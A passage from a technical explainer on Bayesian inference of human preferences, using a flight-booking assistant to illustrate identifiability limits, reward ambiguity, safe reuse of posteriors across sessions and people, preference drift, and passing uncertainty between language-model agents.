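The result also covers some doctors who decide badly. If a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and the observer knows this, the same number of decisions is enough. If the observer doesn't know which data the doctor ignores, the number needed grows with 1/ε², and the proof needs a further assumption about how similar the possible decision rules are. If the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as the best possible, the observer cannot determine c precisely even with unlimited data. All of this assumes that the observer knows how the evidence relates to the true diagnosis and that the doctor minimises expected cost, which people often don't do.

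### Contraction in sequential tasks

Contraction is harder to prove when each action affects what the person can do next. In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) proved what they describe as the first contraction guarantee for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Their method is for cases with few demonstrations of the new task but many from earlier tasks whose reward functions are known, such as treatment records in which clinicians wrote down their goals. It estimates the probability of an action under a candidate reward function from the actions experts took under similar reward functions in the earlier tasks, rather than from an assumed formula such as the Boltzmann model.

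They proved that as both sets of demonstrations grow, nearly all the posterior probability falls close to the reward functions that predict the same behaviour as the true one. The theorem assumes that the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth and that the earlier tasks cover the range of possible rewards. They note that it gives no rate of convergence.

The evidence on how fast the posterior narrows comes from experiments. In a simulated sepsis ward, where each state has 46 measurements, the researchers compared their method with a faster approximate method and with a version of the approximate method whose prior came from the earlier tasks. They measured how much value a patient would lose if a policy followed a reward function drawn from the posterior instead of the true one. With fewer than 1,000 demonstration samples, their method's losses were lower than or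 comparable to the other two's in four settings. A low loss is indirect evidence that the posterior has narrowed, because very different reward functions can lead to the same treatment. In a grid of 25 squares with a separate reward for each, the posterior mean led to the right square but gave wrong rewards for some others. The method worked better when the researchers described rewards with two or three weights.

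### A person still learning their own tastes

So far, the traveller has had a fixed θ and has chosen according to it from the start. But someone who has just begun flying for work may not yet know how much they dislike arriving late. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer while a person is still learning their own preferences. The person's true reward function stays fixed, and they receive rewards that the observer cannot see.

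Their first model makes the weak assumption that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that the total reward the person misses by not choosing the best option grows more slowly than the number of choices. The average loss per choice therefore approaches zero. An observer can then learn the best option by predicting at each step that it is the person's last choice. In the version without changing states, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, this observer's total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1.

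But the observer cannot in general learn how much the person values the other options. The proof considers someone who chooses the same option every time. This person has no regret whether that option is the only good one or all the options are equally good. The observer sees identical behaviour in both cases, so any estimate must be far from at least one of the two reward functions. Because this holds at every step, the total error can grow in proportion to the number of steps, whatever algorithm the observer uses. For example, an assistant that has watched a traveller settle on the morning flight can book that flight again, but if the airline cancels it, the record may not show whether the traveller would rather leave at noon or the night before.

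The second model assumes that the person keeps making mistakes. At each step, the person chooses by the Boltzmann model using their current estimates of the rewards, and the total error of these estimates grows more slowly than the number of choices. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option and estimates the difference in reward between two options by dividing the logarithm of the ratio of their counts by β. If a traveller has bought the more expensive of two flights 62 percent of the time and β is 0.05, the estimated difference is log(0.62/0.38)/0.05, or about 10 dollars. Early choices distort the counts, but their share of the record shrinks as choices accumulate. If the person's total error grows like the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows at nearly the same rate, so the average error falls towards zero.

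This positive result requires the observer to know β and the person to have tried every option at least once, and the bound becomes very loose for options the person rarely chooses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would need exact knowledge of the rewards, so it is an odd model of someone with limited abilities. They conjecture similar guarantees for two other measures of error, one of them based on the best option. The person's mistakes make the full reward function recoverable here, because someone who always chose the same option would give the observer nothing to compare it with.

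### A ridge that no number of choices removes

In the earlier example, the traveller has a fixed θ and an unknown β, and always faces the same 40-dollar premium for an hour saved. The choice probabilities then depend only on the product β(θ − 40), so the three pairs that fit a 62 percent purchase rate equally well all lie on the curve θ = 40 + 0.5/β (90 dollars with β at 0.01, 50 with 0.05 and 42.50 with 0.2). Plotted against θ and β, the likelihood forms a ridge along this curve. The Fisher information is zero along the ridge, so the Bernstein-von Mises theorem doesn't apply to the pair (θ, β).

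The prior determines where along the ridge the posterior concentrates. Suppose the designer starts with a flat prior on θ from 0 to 100 dollars and gives each of those three values of β a probability of 1/3. A purchase rate between 61 and 63 percent corresponds to an 8.50-dollar range of θ if β is 0.01, a 1.70-dollar range if it is 0.05 and a 0.42-dollar range if it is 0.2. A flat prior assigns probability in proportion to these ranges, so as the number of choices grows without limit, the posterior approaches 0.80 on 90 dollars, 0.16 on 50 and 0.04 on 42.50. If the designer had instead given the middle value of β a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1, the same record would have led to a probability of 0.60 for 50 dollars.

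If an assistant reports 80 percent confidence in 90 dollars after thousands of bookings, that confidence comes from its prior, because the bookings favour none of the three pairs over the others. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) gives the general rule. The unknowns are divided into a part φ that the data can reveal and a part λ that they cannot. For any dataset, the posterior for λ given φ equals the prior for λ given φ. Here φ is the product and λ is β. The paper adds that learning φ can still teach something about λ, because some combinations of the two may be impossible. In the flight example, the product is positive and β cannot be negative, so the assistant can be certain that θ is above 40 dollars without knowing β.

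*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes the limit in similar terms, with the data determining a region and the prior determining how probability spreads within it. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that in some models a prior can make a parameter identified in the Bayesian sense when the data alone do not identify it. A posterior can therefore be narrow because of the prior rather than the observed choices. Recomputing it with a different prior is a simple test, because an unidentified direction will shift with the prior however long the record of choices is.

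Varying the premium distinguishes the three pairs fairly quickly. At a premium of 60 dollars, they predict that the traveller will take the more expensive flight 57 percent, 38 percent and 3 percent of the time. About thirty such choices would typically change the odds between θ = 90 dollars and θ = 50 dollars by a factor of ten. Another way to distinguish the pairs is to ask a question whose right answer is known. If two flights are identical except that one costs 20 dollars more, θ drops out, and the rate at which the traveller mistakenly picks the more expensive one reveals β directly.

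### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

In longer tasks, there are more ways to change the reward function without changing the evidence. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes leave each kind of evidence unchanged, assuming unlimited evidence of that kind.

Potential shaping is the best-known change of this kind. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

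$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where a is the action and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose an assistant infers a reward for each leg of a journey, with γ close to 1. It could add 20 dollars to every leg that ends in Frankfurt and subtract 20 dollars from every leg that starts there. A journey through Frankfurt gains 20 and then loses 20, so its total is unchanged. Choices between complete journeys cannot show whether the traveller likes arriving in Frankfurt or dislikes leaving it. To break the tie, the assistant could ask about separate legs and leave out what follows.

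Another change redistributes reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the average. Suppose a flight is late half the time. An on-time arrival might be worth 40 dollars and a late one nothing, or both might be worth 20. The average is 20 either way, so the traveller behaves the same. If the airline starts arriving on time nine times in ten, the averages become 36 and 20. Skalse and colleagues proved that this ambiguity can leave a learned reward almost unconstrained wherever the odds differ between the setting where it was learned and the one where it is used. Choices among flights with different delay rates would provide the missing evidence.

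The table lists their main results, along with evidence that would reduce each ambiguity. In all but the second and third rows, the scale of the rewards also remains unknown, because multiplying them all by the same positive number would fit the evidence equally well. The rewards in states the person can never reach remain unknown too.

| Unlimited evidence | What it leaves open | What would help |
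|---|---|---|
| Actions of a perfect chooser | Any change that keeps the best actions best | Choices in other environments |
| Actions of a Boltzmann chooser, β known | Potential shaping and redistribution | Comparisons of single steps, or different odds |
| Noisy comparisons of complete journeys, β known | Shaping that gives every starting point the same Φ | Comparisons of parts of journeys |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of journeys | In some environments, everything except their order and which steps are worth zero | Choices between gambles |
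| Choices between gambles on complete journeys | Shaping that gives every starting point the same Φ | Comparisons of parts of journeys |

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones. A traveller who never errs and always pays 40 dollars more for a flight that saves an hour shows only that the hour is worth at least 40 dollars. If the traveller errs at a known β, a purchase rate of 62 percent shows that the hour is worth 50 dollars. Mistakes become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows, so their frequency reveals its size. This advantage depends on knowing β and on people making mistakes exactly as the Boltzmann model describes. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, many other kinds of noise do not reveal the size of the difference. Their most favourable result, for noisy comparisons of parts of journeys, also relies on unusual questions, such as whether a single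 step is better than nothing.

An unidentified direction is harmless when the same action is best under every reward function along it. If the assistant only ever books journeys in the same environment, most of the changes in the table make no difference to the best booking. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they reveal only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. An assistant that knows a traveller prefers a direct flight to a connection, and a connection to being stranded overnight, still cannot decide whether to book a cheap connection with a 10 percent risk of being stranded, because that depends on how much worse being stranded is. The ridge is harmless at a 40-dollar premium, where the more expensive flight is best for all three values of θ, but not at 60 dollars, where it is best only for θ = 90.

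### Preferences or irrationality

Varying the choices breaks most of these ties because the form of the choice model is given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if nothing is known about the planner, their term for what turns a person's preferences into actions. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy, and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to find both the planner and the reward function.

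Any reward function can fit a person's observed behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy. An observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function by watching the person, even in every possible environment. Acting on a guess can also be risky, because whatever the observer does, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

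Preferring simple explanations, as scientists do elsewhere, does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and identified three absurd explanations that are close to the shortest possible. In the first, the person wants nothing and just carries out the policy. In the second, the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do. In the third, the person wants the opposite and is perfectly irrational. Each takes only a few more lines of code than the policy, and no explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because every explanation must generate it.

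The same argument applies to sensible explanations. If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, so do the negated reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, and this second pair needs almost no extra code. The flight formula, for example, contains only the product of β and the reward, so a traveller with negative β who wants the worse flight makes the same choices as one with positive β who wants the better one. A designer who requires β to be positive rules out the first traveller by assumption.

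Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanations people would find reasonable are more complex than the absurd ones. In support, they point out that a full account of someone's biases would need a great deal of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational. The proofs cover only programming languages in which a few basic operations are short, because the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could design a language that makes the right answer short, but they would have to know the right answer first.

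More observations of behaviour cannot break this tie. Breaking it requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They infer that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The assumptions can be fairly weak. Laidlaw and Russell recovered the doctor's preferences exactly by limiting how the doctor could go wrong, without assuming good decisions. Asking the person doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because answers are behaviour too. An assistant that treats a complaint about a slow flight as evidence that the traveller wants a faster one assumes that people usually complain about things they dislike.

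## Carrying a posterior into a new session, task or person

After a month of bookings, the flight assistant has a posterior over how much its traveller will pay to save an hour. Starting the next session from a flat prior would discard that information. Posterior reuse means using a posterior from earlier evidence as the prior for a later inference, about the same traveller or another one. It can spare a person dozens of choices, but it can also give the new inference a confidence that no evidence supports. Because the assistant updates the carried-over posterior with each later choice instead of starting afresh, such an error can persist for a long time.

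### When reuse is exact

Reusing a posterior in a new session loses no information if the preferences θ and the choice model are the same in both sessions, the new choices are independent of the old ones given θ, and the assistant carries over the full distribution.

The full distribution covers everything the assistant is unsure of, which may be more than θ. For the traveller who buys the more expensive flight 62 percent of the time at a fixed 40-dollar premium, a flat prior led to a posterior of 0.80 on θ = 90 with β = 0.01, 0.16 on θ = 50 with β = 0.05, and 0.04 on θ = 42.50 with β = 0.2. A program that saves separate distributions for θ and β loses track of which values go together. When the next session multiplies the two distributions, a third of the probability lands on pairs that the traveller's choices had ruled out, such as θ = 90 with β = 0.05, under which the traveller would have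 bought the more expensive flight 92 percent of the time.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the log contains one purchase of the dearer flight, and the assistant reads the log again at the start of each session.

| Readings of the same purchase | Probability that θ is 50 | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 37 dollars |
| 2 | 0.69 | 43 dollars |
| 5 | 0.92 | 48 dollars |

After the second reading, the assistant will pay a 40-dollar premium that it would have refused after the first. After five readings, its posterior is the same as if the traveller had bought the more expensive flight five separate times.

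A correct update would not move at all. Holcblat and Grønneberg (2018), in *On Econometric Inference and Multiple Use of the Same Data*, prove that a second use of the same data leaves a Bayesian posterior unchanged. Once the assistant has counted choice c, c is part of what it knows, so the probability of observing c given that knowledge is 1 for every value of θ:

$$P(\theta \mid c, c) \propto P(c \mid \theta, c)\,P(\theta \mid c) = 1 \times P(\theta \mid c)$$

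The faulty program multiplies by P(c | θ) a second time, when it should multiply by 1. As Holcblat and Grønneberg put it, Bayesian theory does not justify claiming a different posterior after reusing the same data.

It is easy to count the same evidence twice. An assistant may load a saved profile together with the log that produced it, or treat one booking as three because it appears as a click, a confirmation email and a calendar entry. It is worse if the assistant books flights on its own initiative and later reads those bookings as the traveller's choices, because it is then using its own guess as evidence that the guess was right. Designers can also double count, by looking through the log to pick a sensible prior and then updating that prior on the same log. Holcblat and Grønneberg regard this partial, informal knowledge of the data as the harder problem, since nobody can write down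 exactly what a person has absorbed from earlier studies or from living through the events. They are writing about economics, where many studies use the same few databases.

An assistant can avoid most of this double counting by keeping a list of the choices already counted in each posterior and skipping them when they reappear. The clearest sign that the list is missing is a posterior that narrows when the traveller has made no new choices.

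The list also makes it possible to merge two posteriors. Suppose a phone and a laptop both start from the posterior after one purchase, and each then observes one further purchase that the other does not. Each now gives 50 dollars a probability of 0.69. Multiplying their posteriors would give 0.88, because the original purchase would count twice. If A and B are the two sets of evidence, the correct rule divides by the posterior from the evidence they share:

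$$P(\theta \mid A \cup B) \propto \frac{P(\theta \mid A)\,P(\theta \mid B)}{P(\theta \mid A \cap B)}$$

This gives 0.80, the same as counting each of the three purchases once. The division also keeps the prior from being counted twice, which would change the result unless the prior were flat.

### Choices that share a cause

Treating ten different bookings from one stressful month as independent is a milder form of counting copies of one booking as separate evidence. Holcblat and Grønneberg cite a result that makes this precise. Given two dependent quantities, one can always write the second as a function of the first and some independent randomness. Counting both at full weight therefore counts part of the first one again.

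The effective sample size puts a number on the loss. Let n observations each have variance s², and let every pair have correlation ρ given θ. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Independent observations would give s² divided by their number, so the n correlated ones are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

A hundred choices with a correlation ρ of only 0.1 between them count as about 9 independent choices. For roughly balanced choices, the standard deviation is about 40/√n dollars, so an assistant that ignores the correlation reports a standard deviation of 4 dollars when it should report about 13. The effective number of choices can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here, so another thousand choices under the same shared influence would add less than one to it.

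Choices from different circumstances provide more information. If the hundred choices come from ten separate trips, and the correlation of 0.1 holds only within a trip, they provide about as much information as 53 independent choices.

If the designer has an estimate of ρ, a rough correction is to multiply the logarithm of each choice's probability by n_eff/n before updating. With a correlation of 0.5, five purchases of the more expensive flight on one trip count as 1.67 purchases, and the probability that θ is 50 is 0.64 instead of 0.92. A better correction is to add the shared cause to the choice model as a separate unknown, such as a shift in θ that applies to one trip only. Neither correction works with data from a single trip alone, because if all the choices shift together, there are no other choices to compare them with.

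### When the traveller's preferences change

So far we have assumed that θ is the same in every session. But people's preferences change when they change jobs, have children or get tired of airports, so a long record mixes choices made under different values of θ. The usual symptom is that a very narrow posterior begins to predict recent choices worse than older ones.

The simplest drift model is a random walk. Between one choice and the next, θ moves up or down by a random amount, with a standard deviation of, say, 2 dollars. Before each update, the assistant therefore adds 2² to the variance of its posterior, and then the new choice narrows it again. At first the narrowing is larger. As the posterior gets tighter, each choice removes less variance, until the two effects cancel. If a balanced choice carries as much information as a measurement of θ with a standard deviation of 40 dollars,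 the variance V at which they cancel satisfies

$$\frac{1}{V} = \frac{1}{V + 2^2} + \frac{1}{40^2}$$

The solution is V = 78, a standard deviation of about 8.8 dollars. More choices cannot reduce the uncertainty below that. This minimum is approximately the square root of the product of the two standard deviations, √(2 × 40), or about 8.9, so halving the drift lowers it only by a factor of about 1.4.

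Discounting does nearly the same thing without an explicit model of drift. The assistant multiplies the log probability of each past choice by γ raised to the power of the choice's age, with γ slightly below 1. For a θ that drifts by 2 dollars per choice, the table compares the standard deviation the assistant would report after a long record with its actual typical error.

| Discount γ | Past choices are worth | Reported standard deviation | Typical error |
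|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 choices | 17.9 dollars | 13.6 dollars |
| 0.90 | 10 choices | 12.6 dollars | 10.1 dollars |
| 0.95 | 20 choices | 8.9 dollars | 8.8 dollars |
| 0.99 | 100 choices | 4.0 dollars | 14.3 dollars |
| 1 (no discount, after 400 choices) | 400 choices | 2.0 dollars | 23.2 dollars |

With a forgetting factor of 0.95, a choice loses half its weight after about 14 further choices, and the remaining error is due almost equally to noise in the choices and to the estimate lagging behind θ as it changes. Forgetting too slowly is worse than forgetting too fast. An assistant that forgets too fast is more uncertain than it needs to be, but one that never forgets reports an uncertainty of 2 dollars when its estimate is typically off by 23 dollars.

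*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) applies the same kind of discount to the comparisons used to train a language model, weighting each by γ raised to the power of its age. Its error analysis includes a separate tracking term, which sums the gaps between a person's preferences at each comparison and their preferences at the end. A smaller γ makes old comparisons contribute less to that term but leaves less evidence to average over.

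Discounting old evidence at a single rate mainly suits preferences that drift steadily. The survey *Deep reinforcement learning for search, recommendation, and online advertising* (2018) describes a more flexible method, in which many candidate reward mappings each follow their own random walk and the system uses whichever ones fit well at the time. People may also switch back and forth between modes. A traveller might value an hour at 50 dollars on business trips and 10 on holiday, and a discounted average would drift between the two values without describing either for long. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) instead learns a separate set of weights for each mode, along with how the person moves between modes. In its simulations, the method recovered the weights of both modes, faster for the mode in which the simulated user spent more time. An assistant that had discounted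 its old evidence about a mode would have to relearn that mode when it returned.

### Forgetting only what has changed

A traveller whose employer starts paying for flights may suddenly value time much more, while disliking night arrivals exactly as much as before. Discounting the whole record would make the assistant relearn both preferences. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) address such partial shifts in a system that picks which of several language models' responses to show each user. The system keeps a matrix recording how much evidence it has in each direction of a learned feature space, and in the standard version the uncertainty in any direction can only shrink. They found that after a shift, the system's errors on qualities it had learned well, such as factuality, were largest for the users who cared most about that quality. The system had stopped exploring there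 because it was already confident.

Their method adds uncertainty back when its error in predicting a user's rating of a response exceeds that user's running average error. It adds this uncertainty only along the response's feature direction, in proportion to the square of the error. A cap keeps uncertainty in any direction from rising above its level before any data.

They tested it on 1,500 people's ratings of responses from 21 language models, adding the preference shifts themselves. At a moderate amount of drift, it scored 4 points higher than always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget uniformly. A model that stopped learning after its initial training did worse than random choice. When preferences were stable, the method did about as well as always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating.

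The trigger cannot distinguish a changed preference from an ordinary mistake, and it fired in about 40 percent of interactions. The false alarms seem to have done little harm in these tests. But the flight traveller goes against a settled preference more than a third of the time when 10 dollars are at stake. With a chooser that erratic, one unexpected choice is weak evidence of change, and a cautious designer would wait for several.

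The assistant can also notice a change in preferences only if it still sees choices that would reveal it. In *PREFER* (2026), a system writes summaries of product reviews tailored to one reader, and a simulated reader's interest moves gradually from one aspect of the product to another. Two versions of the system lagged behind this change because feedback arrives only after each summary. The version that selected review passages partly at random shifted its estimate towards the new aspect. The version without that randomness recovered more weakly, probably because it kept selecting the kind of passage that suited the earlier interest. Choosing questions for their informativeness has a similar weakness. In the simulations of *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), its advantage over asking random questions was smaller when the change in preferences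 was larger, though the advantage survived when there were few features or the change came early.

### A new kind of trip, or a new traveller

A different task or person means a different θ, though usually a related one. Suppose 100 business bookings have given the assistant a bell-curve posterior for the value of an hour of the traveller's time, with a mean of 50 dollars and a standard deviation of 4, and the traveller now asks for a family holiday. If this value typically differs by 15 dollars between kinds of trip, the starting belief for holidays should keep the mean of 50 but have a standard deviation of √(4² + 15²), or about 15.5. The 100 business bookings then provide about as much information as 7 balanced holiday choices.

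Suppose the traveller values an hour on holiday at only 20 dollars. After 20 balanced holiday choices, an assistant that had copied the business posterior unchanged would on average estimate 45 dollars and report a standard deviation below 4, so its estimate would be more than six standard deviations too high. An assistant that had first widened the posterior would estimate about 27 dollars and report a standard deviation of about 8. A flat prior would have done slightly better here because 20 is unusually far from 50, but it would do worse for most travellers.

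With a hierarchical prior, the system can learn the figure of 15 dollars from the tasks themselves. Each task has its own θ, drawn from a common distribution, and the system puts a further prior (a hyperprior) on that distribution. The more similar θ is across earlier tasks, the narrower the common distribution becomes and the more the system carries over to a new task. If θ varies widely, the system starts the new task nearly from scratch. With only one earlier task, the data don't show how much tasks differ, so the figure depends on the hyperprior.

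Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf built such a model for demonstrations in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011). It covers one expert who performs several tasks as well as several experts who want different things from the same task. Reliability has a common distribution too, so the system can carry over how error-prone demonstrators tend to be as well as what they want. They also proposed a version that doesn't assume the Boltzmann model. It starts from a prior on how far the demonstrated policy falls short of the best one, and spreads probability over the reward functions under which the shortfall is no larger than that amount.

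In one experiment, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf kept the total number of demonstrations at 10 and varied the number of tasks between 1 and 10. The advantage of their hierarchical model over simply imitating the demonstrator grew with the number of tasks. In another, they generated random tasks with one 50-step demonstration each and compared the hierarchical model with one that assumed a single reward function behind all the demonstrations. An assistant in effect makes the same assumption when it copies a posterior from one traveller to the next. With 20 tasks, both models led to better policies than the demonstrator's, and the hierarchical model's were clearly the best. As the number of tasks increased, the hierarchical model improved, while the single-reward model slowly got worse because it was averaging people or tasks too different for the average to be useful. The rewards in this experiment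 were drawn from a hierarchical distribution, which favours the hierarchical model. The comparison therefore shows the effect of pooling when tasks differ in the way the model assumes, but is weaker evidence of how real people's preferences vary across tasks.

### Demonstrations as the prior for comparisons

Reuse can also carry a posterior from one kind of evidence to another. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, first have a person demonstrate a task, and then use the resulting posterior as the prior for a series of comparisons between two robot movements. The demonstrations give a broad idea of what the person wants, and the comparisons refine it. If ω is the list of reward weights and Φ(ξ) the list of feature totals along demonstration ξ, the starting belief is

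$$b_0(\omega) \propto P(\omega)\,\exp\Bigl(\beta_D\;\omega \cdot \sum_{\xi} \Phi(\xi)\Bigr)$$

The rationality parameter for demonstrations, β_D, is set to 0.02, while the model of comparisons in effect uses 1. A clumsy demonstration therefore moves the belief only a little. The formula assumes that a person gives each demonstration without thinking about the previous ones.

With simulated people, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons estimated preferences as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 with a robot arm. Three demonstrations were not reliably better than one. In the driving task they helped only during the first 10 comparisons, and with the robot arm they did worse than one, though still better than none. Good demonstrations are harder to give with the arm, and Bıyık and colleagues explain that several poor ones concentrate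 the prior further from the truth, and some of the comparisons then go towards correcting this. If the poor demonstrations had similar errors, this would also be a case of counting correlated evidence as independent.

A system that learns from both demonstrations and comparisons should provably collect the demonstrations first. Order doesn't matter for a fixed set of evidence, but the system uses its current belief to choose its comparisons. A better belief at the start therefore leads to more useful comparisons, while a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives.

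Fifteen people then trained a physical robot arm both ways, with five demonstrations alone and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. The researchers tested the learned rewards on layouts that differed from the training layout. Participants rated the robot trained with comparisons as better at the task and preferred that system, but they did not find it significantly easier to use. Several of the rewards learned from demonstrations alone put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. This did no visible harm in training, but in a test layout where the obstacle stood closer to the robot, the robot did not try to reach the goal.

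Demonstrations can also reveal a different θ from the one the system should act on. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do themselves. A posterior from someone's own driving would then be a biased prior for how their car should drive. Widening that prior would help only if there were enough later comparisons to correct the estimate.

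### Priors fitted to earlier estimates

A company with thousands of past users may build the prior for a new user from its estimates of earlier users' preferences. Each estimate already contains the prior that produced it, so the estimates are not purely data. *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* (Siahkoohi and Alemohammad, 2026) analyses the same practice in imaging. For instance, a seismic survey records echoes from underground rock, but some features of the rock leave no trace in the echoes. Researchers reconstruct an image from each survey with an older method that fills in those features by assumption, and then train a new prior on those images.

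Suppose the archive holds random samples from the old method's posteriors. Written in this section's terms, with c for one person's whole record of choices, the prior fitted to a very large archive is

$$P_{\text{new}}(\theta) = P_{\text{old}}(\theta) \times \text{average over people of } \frac{P_{\text{old}}(\theta \mid c)}{P_{\text{old}}(\theta)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the ratio on the right equals P(c | θ)/P(c). If two values of θ give every possible record the same probability, this ratio is the same for both, so their relative probability in the new prior is the same as in the old one. The new prior therefore keeps the old assumption along any unidentified direction, however many people contributed, but improves along the directions that the data reveal. Rebuilding the archive with the new prior and fresh measurements from the same instrument changes nothing along the unidentified directions,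 even after many rounds.

Most real archives hold only the single best reconstruction for each measurement. When several candidates fit equally well, the old method always picks the same one. A prior fitted to such an archive therefore has zero width in the directions that the measurements don't constrain, which wrongly implies certainty there.

Siahkoohi and Alemohammad tested this on simulated seismic imaging and groundwater flow, comparing priors trained on archives of single best estimates with priors trained on the truth. With the archive-trained priors, intervals contained the truth less often in the unidentified directions than in the others, a gap that did not appear with the truth-trained priors. The paper also gives a formula for the simplest case of a frozen assumption, where all the distributions are bell curves and the old assumption has the right centre. If the old assumption's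 spread is half the true spread, a nominal 95 percent interval contains the truth only about 67 percent of the time.

Their experiments do not involve preferences, so applying the result to travellers is an inference. However, the proof requires only that the data depend on the unknowns through some quantity that the measurements reveal. Travellers who always face the same 40-dollar premium meet that condition, because their choices depend only on β(θ − 40). If the designer starts with the earlier prior that gave β = 0.05 a probability of 0.8, the posterior for a traveller who buys the more expensive flight 62 percent of the time assigns a probability of 0.60 to 50 dollars, 0.38 to 90 and 0.02 to 42.50. An archive of posterior samples preserves these proportions, whereas an archive of best guesses records 50 dollars for every such traveller and β = 0.05 for everybody.

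The next traveller with the same record asks about a 60-dollar premium. With the prior from posterior samples, the more expensive flight is worth, on average, about 5 dollars more than it costs, because there is a 0.38 probability that θ is 90. With the prior from best guesses, the assistant is certain that the flight is worth 10 dollars less than it costs. The first prior may also be wrong, since its 0.38 came from the designer's original guess about β, but later evidence can still correct it.

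The designer cannot detect either problem using only the archive and more choices at the same premium, because travellers who differ only along the unidentified direction produce identical records. The designer can still work out that direction from the choice model and the range of premiums alone, but removing the false confidence requires outside information. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad propose two sources: a second instrument that measures what the original one misses, and a small set of cases with known true values. For the flight assistant, the second instrument is a different premium. The known cases could be travellers whose β the designer has measured by offering them identical flights at different prices.

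The designer can use the known cases to guarantee the interval's coverage even if the prior is badly wrong. The designer measures how far each true value lies from the prior's prediction, in units of the prior's standard deviation, and makes the next person's interval wide enough to cover the required share of those errors. The prior must have some spread to serve as the unit, and the known cases must resemble the people the system will serve. A 95 percent interval requires at least 19 known cases. The guarantee holds on average over people, so coverage may be below 95 percent for some types of traveller.

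### Handing over a conclusion without its uncertainty

Systems that divide work among several language-model agents can lose a posterior within a single session. One agent might read the traveller's history and write "values an hour at about 50 dollars" for a second agent that books flights. The note would be the same whether the first agent put a probability of 0.53 or 0.98 on 50 dollars. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a near-tie between several options becomes a single query, field or answer that the next agent treats as settled. In the paper's experiments with several language models, passing an uncertainty signal along with the output reduced the receiving model's overconfidence every time.

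In the flight example, if the booking agent turns the note into a probability of 0.98 for 50 dollars and 0.01 for each of the others, it will pay a 40-dollar premium. The traveller would have to choose the cheaper flight five times in a row before the agent's mean fell below 40, whereas the mean of the original posterior was already 37. The agent using the note would also put less value on letting the traveller overrule it.

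A confidence score attached to the note would tell the booking agent that it might be wrong, without saying what the alternatives were. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, pass on the alternatives themselves. The sending agent hands over a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and a compressed piece of the language model's internal state. For open-ended questions, a residual category holds the probability of answers outside the list. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the weights. In one form of the method, the new weight of candidate i is

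$$w_i^{\text{new}} \propto w_i^{\text{old}}\,e^{\rho_i}$$

where ρ_i (here a score, unrelated to the correlation above) says how strongly the new evidence favours that candidate. This has the shape of Bayes' rule, with a learned factor in place of the probability from a choice model.

The tests of LProp used two language models and four question sets, which covered yes-or-no questions, mathematics and problems that require combining several facts. The sending agent saw private evidence, and the receiving agent saw only the handover and later public evidence. LProp gave better answers than four earlier methods in all eight combinations of model and question set, and was better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The gains in answer quality varied widely. On mathematics, the F1 score (a measure of agreement with the correct answer) rose from 0.47 for the best earlier method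 to 0.59 with the weaker model, but only from 0.892 to 0.895 with the stronger one. LProp also processed 61 percent less text on average than a method that has the agent write out reflections on its confidence.

In further tests with one of the models, passing on only the probabilities, or a text summary of up to 128 tokens, corrected fewer wrong answers than the full method. The rule that a full posterior is all the next session needs assumes that the new evidence is independent of the old given the answer, and that the receiver can calculate how probable the new evidence is under each candidate. Two passages about the same event are rarely independent, and a language model has no exact choice model for calculating those probabilities, so the extra internal state in the full method may help it account for overlap between the new evidence and the old.

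LProp needs access to a model's internal states, which most commercial interfaces don't provide, and an agent built on a different model might not be able to read the handover. Training it also requires questions with known answers, which are seldom available for a person's preferences. In simple cases, an agent can do without LProp. A posterior over three values of θ is three numbers, and the agent that read the history could put them in its note, along with a list of the bookings they already include.

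## Checking whether the confidence is deserved

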